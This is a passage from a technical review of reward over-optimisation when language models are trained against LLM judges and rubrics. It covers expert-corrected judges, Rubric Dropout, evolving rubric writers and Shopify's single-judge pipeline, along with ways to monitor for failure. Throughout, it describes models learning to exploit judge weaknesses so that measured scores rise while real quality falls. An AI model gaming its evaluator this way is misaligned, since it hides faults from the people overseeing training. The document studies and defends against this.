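1. **Optimise.** Train the model on the judge's scores, while an expert regularly scores a small sample of its outputs.
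2. **Stop.** Pause when the expert's scores begin to fall.
3. **Collect feedback.** Have the expert review the model's latest outputs in writing.
4. **Update.** Use these reviews to correct the judge, then resume training.

In some of their experiments, they updated the judge at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

Stronger language models served as the expert. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed them. The judge that supplied the reward was based on the same small model as the model being trained.

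For comparison, the researchers also trained directly on the expert's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table shows how much of this gain the cheaper methods achieved:

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated, training stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
| Prompt updated | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert reviews | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
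| Weights updated | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Updating the judge's prompt helped little after the first round, and for the research plans it was no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Ye and Benton suggest that a judge becomes harder to correct through its prompt once a model has trained against it. This is a concern for Shopify, whose calibration methods change only the prompt, although a stronger judge might respond better to new instructions.

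Updating the weights worked much better but needed more reviews. The smallest version used 3,000 to prepare the judge and 1,500 more at each update. At Netflix's rate of 300 labelled outputs a week, the first 3,000 would take ten weeks.

The judge needed the expert's written feedback. When trained only on the expert's scores, it began to mislead the model within 200 steps of every update. Judges trained only on the feedback did as well as those trained on both, which supports Shopify's insistence on detailed reasons. In the experiments with updated prompts, choosing outputs on which the judge was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert worked no better than choosing them at random.

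#### Estimating whether the judge still helps

Ye and Benton also estimate how a small training step changes the quality the expert cares about:

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,E\left[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{judge}}\right]$$

Here η is the step size, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for a response, and $A_{\text{judge}}$ is the advantage calculated from the judge's scores. Suppose the judge passes two of four responses, giving advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the expert scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average of $R_{\text{expert}} A_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.2, so training should improve quality. After several updates, the judge might give the same advantages to a new group that the expert scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is then −0.05, and training would make the model slightly worse.

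The researchers also tracked the correlation between the judge's and the expert's advantages within each prompt. It fell during training, and faster when the model was exploiting the judge. But the expert's scores sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive, so tracking the correlation can't replace checking quality directly. A clean estimate also required around 1,000 expert-scored responses.

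These results come from two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method. A human expert may be less consistent than Opus. If a model learned to exploit a weakness in Opus, that would count as success in these experiments.

### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* slows how quickly a model learns to exploit a rubric, without changing the judge or its criteria. At each training step, it hides a random subset of the criteria for each prompt and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly. The subset changes at the next step, so a trick that satisfies only one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time.

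The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the reference judge on separate test questions. It cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it for occasional checks but not for every reward.

In the medical run without dropout, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The reference scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

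| Test | Criteria hidden | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout only made the decline smaller. In science, the score fell 16 points from its peak with dropout and 22 without it. Stopping at the peak would have helped more, because the model without dropout reached 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. The reference judge was therefore more useful than dropout, provided someone acted on its scores.

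Hiding 30–50% of the criteria worked best, while hiding 60% was worse than hiding none. Most results come from single runs, but at least one of the two main dropout rates beat ordinary training at every model size and on both subjects.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and the system hides each with probability 0.5, all three are hidden at once only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and hides or keeps each group as a whole. It raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

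Dropout would be harder to use with Shopify's rubric. The training rubrics in this study averaged around 30 criteria and the method always kept at least three, so it could hide only one of Shopify's four. If it hid safety, the model would not be penalised at that step for making an unauthorised change to a store. A team could always keep the safety criterion, but then the model could exploit errors in it at every step.

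### Rubrics that change with the model

As a model improves, its responses often all meet the same criteria, so the judge gives them equal scores. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, addresses this by training a second model to write the rubric. This rubric writer reads a group of the current model's responses and writes yes/no criteria that distinguish them. A third model, which never changes, applies the criteria. Training alternates between the rubric writer and the model that answers users.

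Part of the rubric writer's reward measures how well its criteria divide the responses:

$$R_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar{v}_m(1-\bar{v}_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of criterion *m*, and $\bar{v}_m$ is the share of responses that meet it. If four of eight responses meet a criterion, it gets 0.25. If seven meet it, it gets 0.11, and if all eight do, it gets 0.

This reward doesn't depend on which responses are better, so a criterion that only the four worst responses met would also earn 0.25. The researchers therefore apply the criteria to a separate set of responses already ranked by quality, and reward the rubric writer for reproducing the ranking. If those rankings are wrong or out of date, the new criteria can separate responses clearly but score the worse ones higher.

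With 8-billion-parameter models, this method trained better models than a 70-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. Updated rubric writers also worked better than old ones. WeChat Search now uses a model trained this way for all its AI answers. In A/B tests before the switch, users had searched more, spent more time and behaved more positively than with the previous model. The tests compared whole models, so they don't show how much the changing rubrics contributed. More searches can be a bad sign, as the earlier bug at Bing showed.

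Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* that updating a rubric writer on a fixed schedule isn't always enough. They trained one model to write both answers and rubrics, switching between the two tasks at fixed intervals. The share of groups in which every response got the same score was 27–32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000.

Instead of following a fixed schedule, RACE updates the rubric writer only when too many groups of responses receive uniformly high scores. When the scores within a group are close, it checks whether the responses differ. If they are nearly identical, a new rubric won't help, so RACE leaves the group out of training. If they differ, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as training examples for the rubric writer. RACE beat the best fixed schedule on all eight test tasks.

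However, RACE uses the old rubric to decide which of the two saved responses is better. If the old rubric ranked them wrongly by a small margin, the rubric writer gets a higher reward for widening that margin. If their scores were equal, the decision depends on a tie-breaking rule. Expert rankings of a few such pairs would show how often the worse response is treated as the better one.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the rubric writer within every training step. *EvoRubric* (2026) uses one model to write both answers and criteria, but keeps three things fixed: a basic rubric, the grader and a model that checks new criteria.

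Favouring criteria that separate responses is risky. *Rubric Dropout* also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a group's responses differ. In medicine, the method's late average was 27.0, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. The researchers suspect that such criteria are often the ones the model is learning to exploit. DynamicRubric may avoid this problem because it writes new criteria instead of reweighting old ones, but a team using it would still need a check that doesn't depend on the evolving rubric.

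### When one judge runs the whole loop

Shopify's loop uses the same judge to find failures, approve repairs, supply the reward and measure quality offline. Shopify also used it to check a change that makes the model cheaper to run by compressing the agent's system prompt from about 6,000 tokens to 1,500 learned ones. The company reports no measured loss of quality on the judge, but this check would miss any fault that the judge does not detect.

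Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are bad and the judge catches 80 of them. The other 20 never reach the repair system. The panel of frontier models fixes 60 of the 80. The judge sends 16 of the 20 failed repairs to human experts and wrongly approves the other 4, so 4 of the 64 approved repairs enter the training data as good examples when they are still wrong.

Suppose training removes every kind of failure the judge can catch. About 20 in every 1,000 conversations are still bad, but the judge passes them all, so the measured failure rate is zero. The share of bad conversations it catches has fallen from 80% to zero, although the judge hasn't changed.

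False alarms cause a different problem. If the judge rejects a good conversation because of its style, the panel may rewrite the conversation until it passes. The model then learns the judge's stylistic preferences from the rewritten version, and GRPO reinforces them.

Using several models to criticise each failure helps only if they make different mistakes. If three critics each miss a particular fault 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they always miss it together. Even good critics can't find faults in conversations the judge accepted, because they are given only the ones it rejected.

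#### The human part of the loop

Toloka has people label failed repairs blind, and Shopify has people review the labels every week. Shopify's staff start by reviewing a large share of the labels and reduce that share as long as the two teams keep agreeing. Toloka measures label quality as one minus the disagreement rate, and only labels that meet a high standard enter the ground truth set used to test the judge.

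This procedure can correct the judge. An expert may find that a rejected conversation was fine, or that a repair needs knowledge none of the models had. But the experts in this part of the loop see only conversations that scored low, so they can find false failures but not false passes. If they know where the conversations come from, they can also guess the judge's verdict, which makes the blind labelling less effective.

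Merchants' thumbs-down ratings provide a way to find failures that doesn't depend on the judge. Toloka looks for sudden increases in complaints after an update and passes them to the responsible team at Shopify. This should catch refusals and obviously useless answers. It is less likely to catch a plausible sales figure that leaves out refunds, because the merchant may never notice.

Shopify's ground truth also includes randomly sampled traffic, which can contain bad conversations that the judge would pass. Neither company says how often it draws a new random sample. In a loop that retrains the model every day, a sample drawn before training began can't contain faults the model has learned since.

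Reducing the weekly review makes sense while the work stays the same. But agreement on last month's conversations is weak evidence that the judge will be accurate on a new skill or after the model's behavior changes. Shopify should probably review a larger share of conversations again after such changes.

### What each outside check can detect

A separate reference judge is the quickest way to find responses that only the training judge overrates. It can score thousands of responses before a release, and a growing gap between the two judges' scores is a reason to stop training. The model's own log-probabilities and CHERRL's detection agent can provide further warnings. A reference judge can't reveal a weakness that both judges share or a criterion missing from their rubric.

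Human review of a random sample of conversations can find those faults, especially if experts also judge whether each answer was useful overall. The sample should include conversations that the judge passed. If experts check 300 of these and find no failures, the true failure rate among them is probably below 1%. If they check only 25 and find none, the upper limit is about 11%. Reviewers can still miss rare failures and mistakes that the experts share with the judge, so the team also needs to check some answers against the store's data.

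A frozen copy of an old judge shows whether a change in scores comes from the model or from the judge. Suppose a team recalibrates its judge and retrains its model in the same month, and the average score rises from 70 to 78. Having both judges score both models might give:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70 | 76 |
| New model | 72 | 78 |

Only 2 of the 8 points come from the new model, and the other 6 come from a more lenient judge. The comparison doesn't show which judge is right, or whether the 2 points are a real improvement. To find out, experts would need to label some of the conversations where the judges disagree.

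Freezing a judge means keeping its prompt, its rubric and the exact model. If a commercial provider might withdraw that model, the team should also save the old conversations and their expert labels. Running each new judge on those conversations would show whether it gets cases wrong that the previous judge got right.

When one of these checks finds a fault, the team has to do more than correct the judge. Ye and Benton found that over-optimisation was difficult to reverse, so the team may need to go back to an earlier version of the model. Shopify fine-tunes each day on all the conversations it has collected so far, so any that a faulty judge wrongly approved will keep reinforcing the same mistake until someone rescores and removes them.
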